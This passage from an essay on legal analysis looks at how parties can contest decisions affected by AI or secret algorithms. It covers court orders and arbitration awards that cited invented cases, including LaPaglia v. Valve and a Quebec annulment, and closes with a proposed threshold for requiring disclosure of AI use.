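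The case also shows how a system can leave no one able to change a result. Each score depended on other teachers' scores, so the district had said that correcting one would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, at considerable cost. The judge thought that if a public agency's secret algorithm was incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy was for the agency to stop using it for such decisions, not for the company to reveal its secrets. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

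Both courts left the trade secrets intact. In *Loomis* the defendant bore the consequences of the secrecy, whereas in Houston the agency that had bought the secret system would have borne them. The Houston approach is better for official decisions because the agency, unlike the person it judges, can choose another system.

### A party appealing a judgment

Courts have corrected several of their own decisions after parties found signs of AI errors. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a wife in Georgia asked a court to reopen a divorce judgment, and the judge refused. The order, which the husband's lawyer seems to have drafted, relied on two nonexistent cases. After the wife pointed this out on appeal, the appeal court set the order aside, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The invented cases had prevented the appeal court from properly reviewing the wife's claim, so it did not first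 decide whether the order could stand on other grounds.

In July 2025, a lawyer for the drug company CorMedix wrote to Judge Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, about a decision against the company. The decision contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of several cases. The judge withdrew it within about a day and later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks.

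The same month, the state's lawyers in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Mississippi case on diversity teaching, asked the judge about the invented material in his order. He replaced the order with a corrected version within days but at first refused to give a fuller explanation. He did not disclose the cause, his clerk's use of AI, until months later, in October 2025, after a US senator had asked.

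Parties caught the errors in all three cases by reading the decisions closely. They also had to act quickly. In a US federal civil case, a party normally has 28 days to ask the judge to change a judgment and 30 days to appeal, or 60 if the federal government is a party. An appeal court generally decides questions of law afresh, so it can correct a wrong legal conclusion without knowing whether AI caused it. For the same reason, it may uphold a decision that cites an invented case if real law supports the result.

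New York's court system keeps judges' prompts, and Williams describes them as subject to disclosure and audit. This makes an investigation possible, but it does not establish that the losing party can demand the prompts. The state's freedom of information law doesn't cover the courts themselves, and courts traditionally keep a judge's deliberations confidential. For now, the records seem more useful to court administrators and disciplinary bodies than to the losing party.

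### A party challenging an arbitration award

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker resolve their dispute instead of a court. Courts usually can't correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes, so the losing party has to show that something was wrong with the process.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, video game buyer John LaPaglia accused Valve, which runs the Steam store, of overcharging customers through an illegal monopoly. He lost in arbitration and asked a California federal court to set the award aside. Morrow Ni LLP's *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025) argued that the arbitrator had combined LaPaglia's claim with 22 others without LaPaglia's consent, refused to hear an important expert report, and outsourced his own role to AI.

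The evidence for the AI claim was circumstantial. The arbitrator had told the parties that he used ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. He had also said he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos, and he issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief. The award contained uncited statements that were not in the record, including one about horror elements on the gaming platform Roblox. A law clerk asked ChatGPT about that passage, and the response was that features such as awkward phrasing suggested AI had written it.

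The petition's strongest evidence is that the arbitrator used facts missing from the record, which the parties had no chance to answer. He could, however, have found them through an ordinary search or already known them. The petition also called the Roblox statement false, saying the platform has no horror elements, but Roblox does host horror games. ChatGPT's opinion on whether AI wrote the text is close to worthless, since a language model cannot reliably recognise AI-written text and people write awkwardly too.

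Valve's reply, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim* (2025), turned the accusation back on LaPaglia's side. An arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for filing citations invented by AI, and the petition quoted an 1853 case that did not contain the quotation. The Volokh Conspiracy traced the quotation to an annotation printed with the case report.

In December 2025, the court dismissed the petition because the dispute did not involve more than $75,000, as federal courts require for this kind of case. It did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would matter. LaPaglia might have lost even if the court had had jurisdiction. Law professor David Horton said in *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn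 an award under the Federal Arbitration Act.

A Quebec court addressed the question in April 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes a claim by an association of care providers for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the association had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice. All the authorities in his analysis were invented.

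Justice Martin Sheehan could not set the award aside for legal error, so he asked whether the arbitrator had followed the parties' agreed procedure. They had chosen a particular person to decide and give reasons, and that person could not delegate the task. The arbitrator had "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome" (translation from Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment*, 2026) by relying on invented authorities.

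The judge then considered how serious the breach was and whether it could have affected the result. According to Commercial Litigation Blog, he found that checking the sources might have led the arbitrator to change his reasoning and perhaps his conclusion. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Invented citations on a minor point might not have justified annulment.

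Even if the arbitrator reached the decision himself and used AI only to find support for it, he would have skipped the test of writing the reasons himself. The judgment cites an observation from an earlier appeal decision that people who try to write reasons for a first impression often discover that the impression was wrong.

The association could prove its case only because the arbitrator had been so careless. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when an award contains no obvious inventions. An arbitrator who adopted a model's decision and then checked that the cited cases existed would leave almost no trace of this in the award. Disclosing AI use beforehand is therefore more useful than trying to detect it afterwards. The American Arbitration Association's guidance tells arbitrators to disclose the AI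 tools they use, Bloomberg Government reports. The AAA also discloses the role of its own "AI Arbitrator", which drafts awards in small construction disputes for a human arbitrator to review, and the parties choose whether to use it.

### What challenges cost

A successful challenge can take a long time and still leave the dispute unresolved. The Quebec arbitrator issued his award on 8 August 2025, the association challenged it in early November, and the court annulled it on 22 April 2026, according to Daily Jus. More than eight months after the award, the parties had to choose a new arbitrator. The new one may well dismiss the claim too, because the judge rejected the association's separate argument that the 90-day deadline was contrary to public policy.

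Contesting a conclusion can expose confidential information on both sides. A log can reveal a client's secrets, and Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) compares it to a legal pad full of notes on strategy. If opponents could routinely demand logs, lawyers might stop keeping them, and their own firms could not then reconstruct an error. Challengers can also expose information by giving it to an AI tool. LaPaglia's lawyers gave ChatGPT only a public part of the award because they knew the service was not secure.

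Some challenges will be tactical. In arbitration, a losing party that cannot appeal on the law has a strong motive to present a legal mistake as an AI mistake. In court, a demand to see every prompt can exhaust an opponent who has no lawyer, even if the judge eventually refuses it.

For written decisions and arguments, a reasonable compromise is to require a specific sign of error before anyone has to disclose how they used AI. Citing a nonexistent case or a fact that isn't in the record would be enough, but an awkward style or a chatbot's opinion would not. The author would first explain where the disputed material came from. If the explanation was inadequate, a judge could privately inspect the relevant part of the log, much as the EU's court requires for trade secrets. This would miss some careful concealment, but it would keep most disputes focused on the quality of the reasoning.

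The same threshold would be unfair to someone contesting a score. The tenant with 34 points has no citation to look up and no reasoning to check for mistakes, so the office has to tell her the score and what lowered it before it can expect her to point to an error.
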